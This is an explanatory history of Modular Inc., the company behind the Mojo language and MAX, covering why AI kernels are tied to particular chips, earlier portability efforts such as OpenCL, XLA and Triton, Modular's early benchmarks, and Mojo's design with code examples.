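# Modular Inc. from its founding in 2022 to its sale to Qualcomm in 2026

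## Why AI software is tied to particular chips

Modular Inc. is a software company that Chris Lattner and Tim Davis founded in 2022 to make AI programs run well on any maker's chips. It developed Mojo, a programming language, and MAX, software that compiles AI models and serves them to users. The chipmaker Qualcomm bought the company in July 2026. An AI program that runs fast on one kind of chip tends to run slowly on another, or not at all, and this problem existed before Modular set out to solve it.

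These chips are accelerators, which do the arithmetic of AI models much faster than ordinary processors. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. AMD and Intel also sell GPUs, Google has its TPU, and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has Trainium.

### From a line of Python to the chip

People who design AI models mostly write in Python, with the help of a framework such as PyTorch, a library from Meta that supplies the standard parts of a neural network. The operation that takes up most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In PyTorch it needs one line, `C = A @ B`. Each number in the result comes from multiplying a row of A, entry by entry, with a column of B and adding up the products:

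$$C_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik} B_{kj}$$

If both matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, that one line stands for about 137 billion multiplications and additions.

Python does none of the calculations itself. PyTorch checks which device holds the matrices and which number format they use, then calls a matching kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator. For an Nvidia GPU, the kernel normally comes from cuBLAS, Nvidia's library of matrix routines. Lattner explains in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 2* (2025) that Nvidia's driver sets aside memory on the GPU, copies the data across and starts the kernel.

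The kernel cuts the result into tiles and gives each tile to a group of threads, which work in parallel. The threads copy pieces of A and B from the GPU's main memory into a much smaller memory beside the arithmetic units, and reuse them there as often as they can because main memory is much slower. On Nvidia's H100, main memory delivers 3.35 terabytes a second and the small memories together deliver about 31, according to *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024).

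The H100 can also do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Since it can fetch 3.35 trillion bytes in that time, a kernel has to do about 295 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. A kernel that does fewer is memory-bound, meaning that the speed of moving data limits it, while one that does more is compute-bound, or limited by the speed of arithmetic. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices is compute-bound, because the arithmetic takes at least 139 microseconds and moving the data takes 30.

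Much of inference (running a trained model to produce answers) is memory-bound. A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for a single user each step multiplies large matrices by a single column of numbers. Reading a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix from memory takes 10 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes about 0.03. Inference servers therefore group many users' requests so that they can read the matrix once for the whole group. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (Ringlein, van Lunteren and colleagues, 2025) calls the open-source server vLLM the de facto standard for this job.

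Engineers can also save memory traffic by fusing kernels. A matrix multiplication is often followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the two steps run as separate kernels, the first writes the whole of C to main memory and the second reads it back to apply ReLU. A fused kernel applies ReLU to each number before storing it. According to Lattner's *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 6* (2025), fusion can as much as double speed in some cases.

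### Why each chip needs its own kernels

The best tile size, the best order of steps and even the bottleneck differ from chip to chip. *Mojo* (Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2025), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee, lists the peak speeds of a version of Nvidia's H100 and of AMD's MI300A. At those speeds, the Nvidia chip can do about 15 operations on 32-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch a byte, and the AMD chip can do about 23. A kernel that does 20 operations per byte is therefore compute-bound on the Nvidia chip and memory-bound on the AMD chip, so an engineer would have to speed it up differently on each.

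The problem also arises between generations of Nvidia GPUs. These chips contain tensor cores, special units that multiply small matrices. The number of threads that must cooperate to use them has grown with almost every generation, from 8 on Volta to 32 on Ampere, 128 on Hopper (the H100's generation) and 256 on Blackwell, according to *TLX* (Guan, Shi and colleagues, 2026). Old code usually still runs on a new chip, but far below what the chip can do.

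FlashAttention shows how far below a chip's peak speed software can run. It is a family of kernels for attention, the operation in which a language model weighs each token of a text against the others. Shah and colleagues found that FlashAttention-2 reached only 35% of the H100's peak, while well-tuned matrix multiplication reached 80–90%. They rewrote it so that some threads only move data while others calculate, and so that the slow exponential function in attention overlaps with matrix work. The new version reached up to 75%. Blackwell then doubled the speed of the tensor cores but not that of the units around them. The exponentials became the bottleneck, and FlashAttention-4 had to rearrange the work again, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Even within Blackwell, the data-centre and consumer chips need differently designed attention kernels, according to *MpFA*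 (2026).

A company that wants 20 operations on 5 chips in 3 number formats would have to write 300 kernels, one for each combination. If it also wants a fused kernel for every ordered pair of operations, it would have to write another 6,000. These figures are illustrative, and one kernel can often cover several cases, but PyTorch has thousands of operations. The important kernels are also large. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) counts 69,197 lines of code in the FlashAttention library for Nvidia chips.

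### What CUDA includes

Nvidia does most of this work for its customers. In 2006 it launched CUDA, a programming system for its own GPUs. CUDA's bottom layer consists of the driver and PTX, a low-level instruction language. The next layer is a language derived from C++ for writing kernels. The libraries sit above that and include cuBLAS for matrix operations, cuDNN for neural network operations, CUTLASS for building fast matrix kernels, and TensorRT for inference. CUDA also has debuggers, and profilers that show where a kernel loses time. When a new GPU appears, Nvidia retunes the libraries, and PyTorch users get much of the new speed without changing their code.

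Lattner argues in *Democratizing AI Compute, Part 3* (2025) that buyers stay with Nvidia partly because it kept its GPUs compatible across generations, so students could learn CUDA on a cheap gaming card and use the same skills in a data centre. Nvidia also tuned its libraries for PyTorch and for Google's framework TensorFlow. Most AI research then happened on Nvidia chips, and new techniques appeared there first, which gave everyone more reason to buy Nvidia.

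Lattner built a company to compete with CUDA, so he is not a neutral source, but outside observers largely agree with him. The graphics-chip analyst Jon Peddie, in *Qualcomm opens Mojo to challenge CUDA* (2026), attributes Nvidia's advantage to 15 years of libraries, tools and developer habit rather than to its compiler. The blogger maderix, in *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, puts the number of CUDA developers at 5.9 million. A rival chip with a better price per operation can therefore still cost a buyer more once months of porting and tuning are included.

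### Compilers, LLVM and MLIR

Engineers can have software generate kernels instead of writing hundreds by hand. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions a chip can run. LLVM, an open-source compiler framework that Lattner helped to start in 2000, made compilers much easier to build by splitting the job in two. A front end translates each programming language into one common low-level code, and a back end translates that code for each chip. Supporting ten languages on ten chips then takes 20 translators instead of 100.

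The common code is too low-level for AI. It represents a matrix multiplication as nested loops that load, multiply and add single numbers. A compiler cannot easily detect from those loops that a tensor core could do the whole multiplication, or that the next operation should run in the same kernel.

MLIR, a newer framework that Lattner's team began at Google, addresses this by representing a program at several levels of detail. Compiler engineers define a "dialect" for each level. A high-level dialect represents a matrix multiplication as a single operation, while lower ones describe tiles, loops and finally machine instructions. The compiler can fuse operations at the top, choose tiles in the middle and pick instructions at the bottom. Mojo builds on MLIR, and Lattner writes in *What about the MLIR compiler infrastructure?* (2025) that Triton and parts of CUDA use it too. He also concedes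 that MLIR did not weaken CUDA's dominance. MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers, and the companies that adopted it built competing ones.

### Earlier and rival routes to portability

Hardware portability means running the same source code on different makers' chips with good performance on each. Most attempts failed because the code did not perform well on every chip.

Apple developed OpenCL and in 2008 handed it to the Khronos Group, an industry standards body, as a common language for GPUs of every make. It became widely used in phones and embedded devices. Lattner, who worked on it at Apple, writes in *What about OpenCL and CUDA C++ alternatives?* (2025) that rival chipmakers didn't share new features with the committee until their products had shipped, and that each maintained its own version of OpenCL. OpenCL never gained a standard way to use tensor cores, and he estimates that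 this often makes it 5 to 10 times slower than CUDA for AI. SYCL, a later Khronos standard, lets programmers write kernels in ordinary C++. Intel made it the centre of its oneAPI tools, and Lattner doubts that other chipmakers will support a system that one competitor controls.

AMD made its HIP language so similar to CUDA that a tool, hipify, can convert much CUDA code automatically. This works well for short kernels. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* lists a 159-line normalisation kernel from vLLM that runs on both Nvidia and AMD chips this way. But converted code still has to be retuned for AMD's chips. For FlashAttention, conversion was not enough, and AMD keeps a separate version of 52,489 lines with its own optimisations.

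XLA and TVM tried to automate kernel writing. Google developed XLA for its TPUs, and it was very good at fusing operations and spreading a large model over thousands of chips. TVM began at the University of Washington in about 2016 and attracted companies including Arm, Qualcomm and Intel. Lattner, who worked on XLA at Google and followed TVM as an outsider, argues that both hid too much of the hardware. He says they suited models made of simple, standard operations but not intricate algorithms like FlashAttention-3, and that on GPUs XLA typically falls back on Nvidia's own libraries. TVM also split into incompatible vendor versions, and in late 2024 Nvidia bought OctoAI, the company TVM's core developers had founded.

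Triton relies less on automation. Philippe Tillet published it in 2019 at Harvard and later took it to OpenAI. The programmer writes Python-like code that states what to do with a block of data, and the compiler decides how to divide the block among threads, when to move data and how to use the tensor cores. Lattner judged in *What about Triton and Python eDSLs?* (March 2025) that Triton commonly ran 20% slower than good CUDA code on the H100 and that moving Triton kernels to AMD was impractical.

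### Where the survivors stand in 2026

That verdict on AMD now looks outdated. A team at IBM Research, with Red Hat and AMD, wrote an attention kernel for vLLM entirely in Triton, and the same source code runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel GPUs. In the team's tests from late 2025, reported on vLLM's blog, the kernel reached 100.7% of FlashAttention-3's performance on Nvidia's H100 when generating long answers. On AMD's MI300, it ran about 5.8 times faster than earlier implementations. The kernel is roughly 800 lines long, and vLLM now uses it by default on AMD chips.

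The result is a narrow counterexample to the idea that only hand-written CUDA can be fast. The test used a single request with a 500-token prompt, which is mostly memory-bound and makes little use of the tensor cores. The portability also took effort. Ringlein and colleagues report that their plain first version in Triton reached 19.7% of the best available performance, so they had to redesign the algorithm and add autotuning, in which software times many variants of a kernel on each chip and keeps the fastest. Intel's GPUs still need their own kernel-level tuning, according to *Xe-Forge* (2026).

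Triton has more trouble with new hardware. Guan and colleagues, most of them at Meta, describe a "compiler catch-up" problem in which Triton users must wait, each time Nvidia adds a mechanism, until the compiler can use it. Their solution, TLX, adds commands to Triton that let programmers assign roles to groups of threads themselves. Meta uses TLX kernels in production, but programmers who write them must handle some of the hardware details that Triton was meant to spare them.

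Triton is nonetheless the strongest of the portable routes. PyTorch uses it by default when it compiles a model, and Nvidia and AMD both support it, though they also promote their own tools. Nvidia's CUDA Tile can serve as a back end for Triton, but the portability it offers is for Nvidia's tensor cores, according to the company's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton*. In February 2026 AMD introduced a kernel language for its own GPUs, which *FlyDSL* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents as a complement to Triton. Inference servers ship many Triton kernels alongside CUDA, CUTLASS and AMD's own library, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

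Google still depends on XLA to train its Gemini models on TPUs, and AWS builds on it for Trainium. Android phones and signal processors still use OpenCL. HIP remains the usual way to port CUDA code to AMD chips.

A newer option is to have AI write the kernels. maderix reports that in March 2026, Nvidia's coding agents spent seven days on attention kernels for a Blackwell chip and beat cuDNN by 3.5% and FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%. A system that Meta put into production the next month cut kernel development from weeks to hours, both on Nvidia's GPUs and on Meta's own chips. If that continues, the 300 kernels will take little effort to write. Someone must still test each kernel and maintain it whenever drivers or models change, so maderix expects the agents to work through compilers rather than replace them. Meta's system already writes some of its kernels in Triton.

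## The founding of Modular and its first product, 2022 to May 2023

### Lattner and Davis

Before Chris Lattner started Modular, he had twice built a replacement for a programming tool that insiders considered good enough. He began LLVM as a graduate student at the University of Illinois, when GCC was the dominant free compiler. Apple hired him in 2005 to make LLVM fit for its products, and he started Clang there, a C and C++ compiler built on LLVM. Jeremy Howard writes in *Mojo may be the biggest programming language advance in decades* (2023) that Google's performance-critical code relies on Clang. Lattner then created Swift, which replaced Objective-C as Apple's main language for iPhone apps. He recalls in *Chris Lattner, Modular*, an interview by the Modular investor DFJ Growth, that he worked on Swift at weekends for a year and a half before he showed it to his manager.

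He became interested in AI in 2016, when he noticed that Apple's Photos app could recognise dogs and cats and realised he had no idea how to write such a program. He left Apple in January 2017, ran Tesla's Autopilot software for about five months and moved to Google that August. There he led work on TensorFlow's infrastructure and the software for Google's TPUs, and his team created MLIR. In 2020 he joined SiFive, which designs processors around the open RISC-V instruction set.

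Tim Davis came from the product side. He had founded a food delivery start-up before Uber Eats existed, and his path to Google involved an acquihire, the purchase of a start-up mainly for its staff, according to the podcaster Alejandro Cremades. GV's *Modular* (2022), a post by the company's first lead investor, credits him with founding TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. Google's managers assigned Davis to help Lattner, who did not welcome the arrangement at first. Lattner recalls Davis telling him that being right mattered less than getting others to understand that he was right.

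Both men had seen that nobody at the large companies had the job of making AI software work well on every chip. According to *Doing it the Hard Way*, a September 2023 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Lattner's task at Google was to build the best compiler for TPUs, and Meta's PyTorch team worked mostly for Meta's own recommendation and advertising systems. Lattner proposed a common software layer in a 2021 conference keynote, hoping that someone else would build it. Lattner (2025) writes in *Modular's bet to break out of the Matrix* that nobody finished one.

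He and Davis began planning their own late that year. They chose a venture-funded start-up because they needed enough money to hire engineers away from companies such as Apple, Google and Meta. Davis (2023) writes in *Our launch & what's next* that they worked in secret for more than 16 months before the launch on 2 May 2023, which puts the start at about January 2022.

### The case for starting again

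In its first post, *The future of AI depends on Modularity*, Modular (2022) bases its case on a comparison between AI software and the C and C++ compilers of the 1990s. Programmers then had to cope with dozens of proprietary compilers, each with its own extensions and faults. GCC ended most of this because it was free and stable and ran on many kinds of machine. But GCC was monolithic, so outsiders could not easily reuse its parts.

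LLVM came as a set of libraries with defined interfaces. According to the post, LLVM was only "on par" with existing compilers for ordinary C and C++ code, but it spread because people could take the pieces they needed. The designers of Rust, Julia and Swift built languages on it. Snowflake, a database company, used it in its query optimiser without first writing a code generator for Intel's chips.

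Lattner and Davis thought AI software was still at the stage C compilers had been at before GCC. TensorFlow, PyTorch and CUDA had grown piece by piece and were hard to extend beyond their original purposes, so other chipmakers had built separate toolchains that shared little code. The founders proposed a single layered system that would work with several frameworks and many chips without requiring customers to rewrite their models.

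They did not expect a large company to build it. Lattner, Davis and Johnson (2022) argue in *The Case for a Next-Generation AI Developer Platform* that Google, Meta and their peers wrote AI software for their own products, clouds and chips, while everyone else relied on "trickle down infrastructure". Supporting all hardware and all clouds made no business sense for these companies, so the work needed a neutral company with no chips, cloud or phones of its own to favour. GV and other investors put in $30 million on that argument. Later that year, Lattner and Davis (2022) added in *Modular is rebuilding AI in the face of a new economy* that the large companies had support teams for the internal users of their AI software but none for external ones.

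This argument about incentives was only partly right. Large companies backed both MLIR and Triton, and such companies do pay for portable software when it cuts their costs or helps sell their chips. The comparison with LLVM is also incomplete, because anyone could use and change GCC and LLVM for free, whereas Modular kept its code closed for its first years. Modular's neutrality came into question in 2026, when it sold itself to a chipmaker.

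### Generating kernels from one source

Modular's engineers first set out to prove that compiler-generated kernels could beat hand-tuned ones at matrix multiplication. This operation takes roughly 45–60% of the running time of popular transformer models such as BERT, an early Google language model, according to *AI's compute fragmentation* (Johnson, Dakkak and Jarvis, 2023).

The obvious alternative was to call the chipmakers' own libraries, as TensorFlow and PyTorch do. Intel offers MKL and oneDNN, AMD has AOCL, and Arm has ACL. Their matrix routines are fast because engineers write them essentially in assembly code, the processor's own instructions, and can use features that compilers do not yet support. But each routine suits one kind of chip and a limited range of matrices, while models in production use hundreds of matrix shapes. Cloud customers also may not know which chip they will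 get. Johnson and colleagues note that an AWS c5.4xlarge machine may contain either of two generations of Intel processor.

Modular instead wrote one kernel, with parameters for the details that vary. One such detail is vector length, the number of bits that a processor handles in one instruction. Intel's Skylake processors work on 512 bits at a time, or sixteen 32-bit numbers. AMD's Zen 2 works on eight such numbers, and Amazon's Graviton 2, an Arm chip, works on four. A conventional library needs a separate loop for each. A parameterised kernel can have one loop that processes `width` numbers at a time, and the compiler sets `width` to 16, 8 or 4 and produces the matching instructions. Engineers can then improve the loop for every chip at once. Tile size, number format and memory layout can also be parameters.

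The team also wanted to avoid a weakness of AI compilers such as XLA and TVM, which generate kernels for specific matrix sizes. A server doesn't know how long a user's text will be until it arrives. It must then compile a new kernel while the user waits or pad the text to a standard length. Padding 70 tokens to 128 makes 45% of the positions padding. Modular's kernels accepted any size at run time, according to Dakkak, Jarvis and colleagues in *The world's fastest unified matrix multiplication* (2023). Programmers could also fuse other operations into them without recompiling the system or knowing how compilers work.

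In *The Shape of Compute*, a June 2025 Latent Space interview, Lattner says the team spent its first year writing MLIR's internal code by hand, which he calls "really horrible". That experience led Modular to create Mojo, and by the launch all its in-house kernels were written in the new language.

### The matrix-multiplication results

Modular published its first results on 20 April 2023. The engineers compared their matrix multiplication kernel with the best-known libraries on three AWS machines, using 32-bit numbers and matrix shapes from BERT, GPT and DLRM, a recommendation model. They repeated each multiplication for two seconds and cleared the processor's caches before each run, so that no library benefited from data left over from the previous run. In a second test, they fused the multiplication with adding a bias and applying ReLU.

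| Processor | Vector length | Speed of Modular's kernel, multiplication alone | Speed of Modular's kernel, fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Skylake | 512 bits | 1.46 times oneDNN | 1.45 times oneDNN, 1.8 times Eigen |
| AMD Zen 2 | 256 bits | 1.6 times AOCL | 2.1 times oneDNN, 2.3 times Eigen |
| AWS Graviton 2 | 128 bits | 1.8 times ACL, 1.2 times Ruy | 1.3 times Eigen, 1.1 times Ruy |

If the figures are right, the same source code beat Intel's, AMD's and Arm's libraries on their own architectures. The comparison with Eigen is the most relevant to portability, because Eigen also runs on many kinds of processor. Modular's lead over Eigen was about 2 times on the Intel and AMD chips but 1.3 times on Graviton, for which Dakkak and colleagues say they had tuned their software less, so the shared source code still needed some work for each chip.

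The Intel result is less impressive than it looks in the table, because Modular gave a ratio only against oneDNN. It described its performance against the Intel libraries as a whole, which include MKL, as "on par or better".

The test also left out pre-packing, an optimisation that matters for inference. A model's weights do not change after training, so a server can rearrange them in memory once, in the order the kernel reads them, instead of on every request. The engineers turned pre-packing off because some of the libraries lack it. With pre-packing on, they claimed only that their kernel was competitive with the libraries that offer it, not that it was 1.5 times faster.

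Modular's comparison of code size is also hard to interpret. Its kernel took up less than 100 kilobytes, compared with 14 megabytes for MKL and 150 megabytes for cuBLAS, but those libraries contain many routines besides matrix multiplication. A month earlier, Modular had given MKL's size as 3.2 gigabytes, so the two posts evidently measured different things.

### The inference engine

On 2 May 2023, the day it introduced Mojo, Modular also showed its first product for running whole models, the Modular Inference Engine. The engine took models that customers had already trained in TensorFlow or PyTorch and ran them on Intel, AMD and Graviton processors. According to Modular's *A unified, extensible platform to superpower your AI* (2023), customers did not have to convert their models first and could use the same installation package on every chip.

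The engine compiled a model when the customer loaded it, fusing operations where it could, then ran it with Modular's own kernels. This made the first load slow but later requests faster, according to Modular's 2024 *MAX FAQ*, published after the engine was renamed. The team had also rewritten the scheduler that divides work among a processor's cores. Lattner told Latent Space that TensorFlow and PyTorch still used a design from Caffe, an older framework, that let one task block a thread while it waited for another. Modular's scheduler did not allow tasks to block, which made response times more predictable.

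Customers could keep their existing serving software, because the engine plugged into TensorFlow Serving and Nvidia's Triton Inference Server (unrelated to the Triton kernel language). At the launch, the presenters swapped the engine into a running system, and it kept working. Modular also advertised a cloud platform that would split very large models across several machines. Only a limited number of early-access partners could use the engine at first, and everyone else had to join a waiting list.

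Modular claimed that the engine made state-of-the-art models 3 to 4 times faster. Faster matrix multiplication could not account for all of that. If matrix multiplication takes 60% of a model's running time, even an infinitely fast kernel would make the whole model only 2.5 times faster. The rest of the speedup had to come from fusion, better scheduling or a slow baseline.

A more detailed test four weeks later suggests that Modular's advantage depended heavily on which framework it was compared with. *Accelerating AI model serving with the Modular AI Engine* (Nikitin and Johnson, 2023) reports tests that used BERT to classify texts of 128 tokens on the same three types of AWS machine. The tests measured throughput, the number of requests the server could answer per second. On AMD and Graviton, Modular reached 2.3 times TensorFlow's throughput and 1.5 to 1.7 times that of PyTorch 2.0. On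 Intel, it reached 3.6 times TensorFlow's throughput but only 1.2 times PyTorch's.

PyTorch was using a version of BERT that Intel had optimised, which made this the hardest of the three comparisons, but Modular was still faster. The margin is also plausible, because if matrix multiplication takes 45–60% of the running time and becomes 1.46 times faster, the whole model should run about 1.17 to 1.23 times faster. The launch figure of 3 to 4 times therefore reflects TensorFlow's performance on Intel more than the gain a customer with well-tuned software could expect.

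### Doubts at the launch

All these figures came from Modular, and most outsiders could not run the engine to check them. The company published its test methods and a dashboard with results for many models and machines. Davis wrote nine days after the launch that over 10,000 individuals and 1,000 enterprises had signed up, "validating our performance claims", although sign-ups are not evidence of the engine's speed.

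By spring 2024 developers could install the engine and run Modular's benchmark tool themselves. Modular then acknowledged that the engine could be slower than PyTorch or TensorFlow on recent laptops and desktops, whose processors mix fast and slow cores, and that it had not yet optimised for systems with 32 or more cores. It also defended testing one request at a time, saying that this was common in production and exposed any inefficiency in the engine itself, and that larger batches had shown the same relative gains.

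Some developers objected to the closed code. In *Mojo = Python with C++/GPU performance?*, a discussion on the Python community's forum, one participant refused to use a proprietary system after bad experiences with corporate versions of free software. Lattner later answered that "consensus kills research". He had learned from OpenCL and MLIR that too many opinions too early slow a project down, and he wanted to solve the hard problems before inviting others in. Keeping the code closed may have helped the engineers, but outsiders had to take the central technical claim on trust.

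The most serious doubt was about GPUs. A Latent Space host told Lattner he had checked Modular's website for its speed on Nvidia's A100 and found that "it's all CPUs". Lattner replied that an AI service also has to load data, prepare it and send results over a network, which CPUs do. He said that much inference still ran on CPUs, that they were easier to obtain and work with, and that they were becoming more like GPUs as they gained matrix units. Above all, he thought it was easier to build a general system and then specialise it than to do the reverse, as he had seen with XLA.

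Lattner's reasons for starting with CPUs are sensible, but they do not show that the method would carry over to GPUs. He later summarized the idea as "if it works on CPUs, it can work anywhere". The three processors in Modular's tests differed in vector length and number of cores, but they all relied on caches that hold recently used data automatically. A GPU kernel has to manage fast memory and tensor cores itself, which the CPU tests did not cover.

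In April 2023, Modular said that GPU results were "coming soon". Its launch post then promised that the same packages would "just work" on CPUs, GPUs and other chips. In September, Latent Space reported that GPU support would arrive that autumn, but a year after the launch, Modular's FAQ still described support for Nvidia GPUs as "in the works".

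## Mojo, from its 2023 launch to the 2026 beta

Modular introduced the Mojo programming language on 2 May 2023, alongside its inference engine. Mojo takes its syntax from Python but compiles to machine code, and it lets programmers control memory, vector instructions and GPU threads directly. The company also said Mojo would grow into a superset of Python, but it stopped making that promise in 2025.

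### Why Modular wrote a language

Modular's engineers built the compiler first and turned to syntax only after their matrix-multiplication tests succeeded, according to *A system programming language for heterogenous computing*, Modular's keynote at the 2023 LLVM developers' meeting. By then they also knew they needed something easier to write than MLIR.

Modular could have extended an existing language such as C++, Swift or Julia. Lattner had already led an attempt at Google to replace Python with Swift in AI. Jeremy Howard, an adviser to Modular, wrote in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Swift Creator's Company Builds New Programming Language 'Mojo'* that the attempt failed for lack of support from Apple and Google. AI developers stayed with Python, so Modular decided its language had to look like Python. Modular's *Mojo vision* adds that the existing languages "were designed for CPUs" and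 lack features that accelerators need. That is too harsh on Julia, which could already run on GPUs through add-on packages.

Modular could also have embedded a small language in Python, as Triton does. A Triton programmer marks a Python function, and a separate compiler translates it for the GPU. This is much less work than building a new language, but Modular objected that embedded languages have poor debuggers and can't change the host language's grammar. The code that loads data and starts the kernels also remains ordinary Python, which is slow. Modular wanted one language for both parts of the program. PyTorch's use of Triton suggests that many kernel writers can tolerate these drawbacks.

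The keynote described a new language as "ridiculously expensive to do right". Modular decided to build one anyway, reasoning that it had enough funding for a long project and a team with experience from Clang and Swift.

### Types, structs and ownership

Python works out what kind of value a variable holds each time the program uses it. Mojo's compiler has to know in advance, which programmers call static typing. They state the types of a function's inputs and output, and the compiler infers most of the others. Instead of Python's classes, Mojo has structs, whose fields have a fixed place in memory:

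```mojo
@fieldwise_init
struct Point(Copyable):
    var x: Float32
    var y: Float32

    def squared_length(self) -> Float32:
        return self.x * self.x + self.y * self.y
```

A `Point` takes up eight bytes, enough for two 32-bit numbers. A similar object in Python would hold references to two separate number objects, and the program could add or remove fields while it ran. A struct's fields can't change in this way, and structs can't inherit from one another. Programmers use traits for some of the same purposes as inheritance. A trait such as `Copyable` lists what a type must be able to do, and a function can accept any type that has the trait.

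Python decides when to free memory by counting the references to each object while the program runs. Mojo's compiler determines most of this in advance, using an ownership system similar to Rust's. Each value has one owner, and Mojo destroys the value when the owner's lifetime ends, according to the *Ownership* chapter of Modular's Mojo manual. A function normally receives a read-only reference to a value. It must declare an argument `mut` to change the caller's value, or `var` to own the value. A caller can transfer ownership of a value with `^`, after which the compiler rejects later uses of the old variable.

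The part of the compiler that enforces such rules is called the "borrow checker" in Rust and the "lifetime checker" in Mojo. The manual gives the example of a function that appends one string to another twice. If a caller passed the same string, "o", for both, the first append would turn it into "oo" and the second would add "oo" to that, producing "oooo" where the programmer probably expected "ooo". Mojo's compiler rejects the call, because a function that can change a value may not hold a second reference to it.

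Mojo lends a value to a function by default, whereas in Rust the function takes the value over unless the programmer marks it as lent at the call. Modular also claims that Mojo runs faster than C++ and Rust because it always passes small values in the processor's registers. The manual gives no measurements for this, and Modular acknowledged in its keynote that the slowdown in C++ occurs only when the compiler does not merge the function into its caller. Mojo's safety checks were incomplete. Modular's *Mojo roadmap* says some situations "still aren't safe by default" and leaves them to the next phase of development.

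### From source code to machine code

Mojo's main tool for portability is the compile-time parameter. The following function, adapted from an example by Zhu and Lattner (2025) in *Building Modern Language Frontends with MLIR*, raises a number to a power:

```mojo
def power[exp: Int](base: Int) -> Int:
    var result = 1
    comptime for _ in range(exp):
        result *= base
    return result
```

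`base` is an ordinary argument, which can change with each call. `exp`, in square brackets, is a parameter, whose value must be available at compile time. For example, `power[3](x)` computes the cube of `x`.

The compiler's front end first translates the function into MLIR. Lattner told PLDB, a site about programming languages, that it does this without building the syntax tree that most compilers use. `exp` has no value yet, so the MLIR code contains a placeholder with a name and a type, and the loop is an instruction to repeat its body `exp` times. This MLIR code is not specific to any chip.

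Mojo's compiler checks types before it fills in the values, so it must sometimes compare expressions whose values it doesn't know. For example, an array of length `x + y` and one of length `y + x` should have the same type. Zhu and Lattner explain that the compiler rewrites such expressions into a standard form and compares the results. With C++ templates, which most GPU libraries use for the same purpose, the compiler usually finds mistakes only once it fills in the values. A small error can then produce pages of messages about the library's internals, whereas Mojo can point to the line that caused it.

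Next, a stage called the elaborator fills in the missing values. For `power[3]`, it makes a copy of the function in which `exp` is 3 and replaces the loop with three multiplications. If another part of the program calls `power[5]`, the elaborator makes a second copy with five multiplications. It can also run ordinary Mojo code during compilation, including code that allocates memory, and store the result in the finished program. In C++, programmers have to write much of their compile-time code in a separate and more awkward style.

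Mojo's standard library defines even basic arithmetic such as multiplication. Its `Int` type is a struct with one field, whose arithmetic methods specify the MLIR operations that perform the calculation. The compiler replaces calls to these methods with the operations themselves, and Modular's MLIR passes then simplify the code, for example by keeping `result` in a register instead of in memory. Because these definitions are in the library, engineers can add a number format or a chip's special instruction there without changing the compiler.

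LLVM does the final translation. The first multiplication, by 1, has no effect, so `power[3]` compiles to about two multiplication instructions. Modular found the results hard to predict when LLVM rearranged loops and created vector instructions, so it switched off those parts of LLVM and left those decisions to Mojo code. The compiler also runs LLVM on each function separately so that many processor cores can share the work.

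Compilation could still be slow. *What We Learned Building Mojo Optimization Pipeline* (2024), a later talk at the same conference, reported that LLVM took 60–80% of the total time. Mojo's many specialised copies gave LLVM a lot of code to process. GPU programs compiled about ten times more slowly with optimisation off than on, because the optimising passes shrink the code before it reaches LLVM.

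### Calls to and from Python

A Mojo program can import a Python module and call its functions, but the standard Python interpreter still runs them. This gives programmers access to Python's libraries without making those libraries faster.

In May 2025, Modular announced that Python programs could now call Mojo, as Slashdot's *Python Can Now Call Code Written in Chris Lattner's Mojo* reported. A team can keep an application in Python and rewrite only its slowest loop in Mojo. One member of Modular's forum described doing this at work so that colleagues could continue using Python. This approach is less ambitious than replacing Python, but it requires much less of new users.

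### One source for two vector widths

A parameter can also depend on the chip, as the vector length does in Modular's matrix-multiplication kernel. The registers that hold the numbers for a vector instruction are divided into lanes, one for each number. A 256-bit register has 256 ÷ 32 = 8 lanes for 32-bit numbers, which Mojo calls `float32`, and a 512-bit register has 16. The function below doubles every number in an array on either kind of processor:

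```mojo
comptime width = simd_width_of[DType.float32]()

def double_all(data: UnsafePointer[Float32, MutAnyOrigin], count: Int):
    var i = 0
    while i + width <= count:
        data.store(i, data.load[width=width](i) * 2)
        i += width
    while i < count:
        data[i] *= 2
        i += 1
```

The first line gets the number of `float32` values that fit into one register of the target processor. Modular's reference page for this function, *simd_width_of*, shows that a programmer can also name a different target. If that number is 8, the first loop loads, doubles and stores 8 numbers at a time, and the compiler produces 256-bit instructions. If it is 16, the same line produces 512-bit instructions.

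For an array of 1,000 numbers, the 256-bit processor runs the first loop 125 times, with nothing left over. The 512-bit processor runs it 62 times, which covers 992 numbers, and the second loop handles the remaining 8 one by one. That makes 70 steps, so doubling the width does not quite halve the number of steps. On a very large array the gain in speed could disappear, because both processors would be memory-bound.

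Programmers rarely need to write the two loops themselves. Modular's *vectorize* describes a library function that takes a loop body and a width and handles the remainder.

The compiler chooses the width, so a finished program suits only the kind of processor it was compiled for. Mojo packages can avoid this by storing the MLIR code from before elaboration. A company can distribute such a package without its source code, and each user's compiler sets the width for that user's machine.

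### Writing a GPU kernel

In Mojo, a GPU kernel is an ordinary function. This one adds an amount to every number in an array:

```mojo
def add_to_all(data: UnsafePointer[Float32, MutAnyOrigin], count: Int, amount: Float32):
    var i = block_idx.x * block_dim.x + thread_idx.x
    if i < count:
        data[i] += amount
```

The function has no loop because the GPU runs it in many threads at once, and each thread handles one number. Threads are grouped into blocks, and the second line calculates which number a thread handles from the block's index, the block's size and the thread's position in the block.

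The program on the CPU, or host, prepares the data and starts the kernel. With imports and copying left out, it looks like this:

```mojo
var gpu = DeviceContext()
var data = gpu.enqueue_create_buffer[DType.float32](1000)
gpu.enqueue_function[add_to_all](data, 1000, Float32(20), grid_dim=4, block_dim=256)
gpu.synchronize()
```

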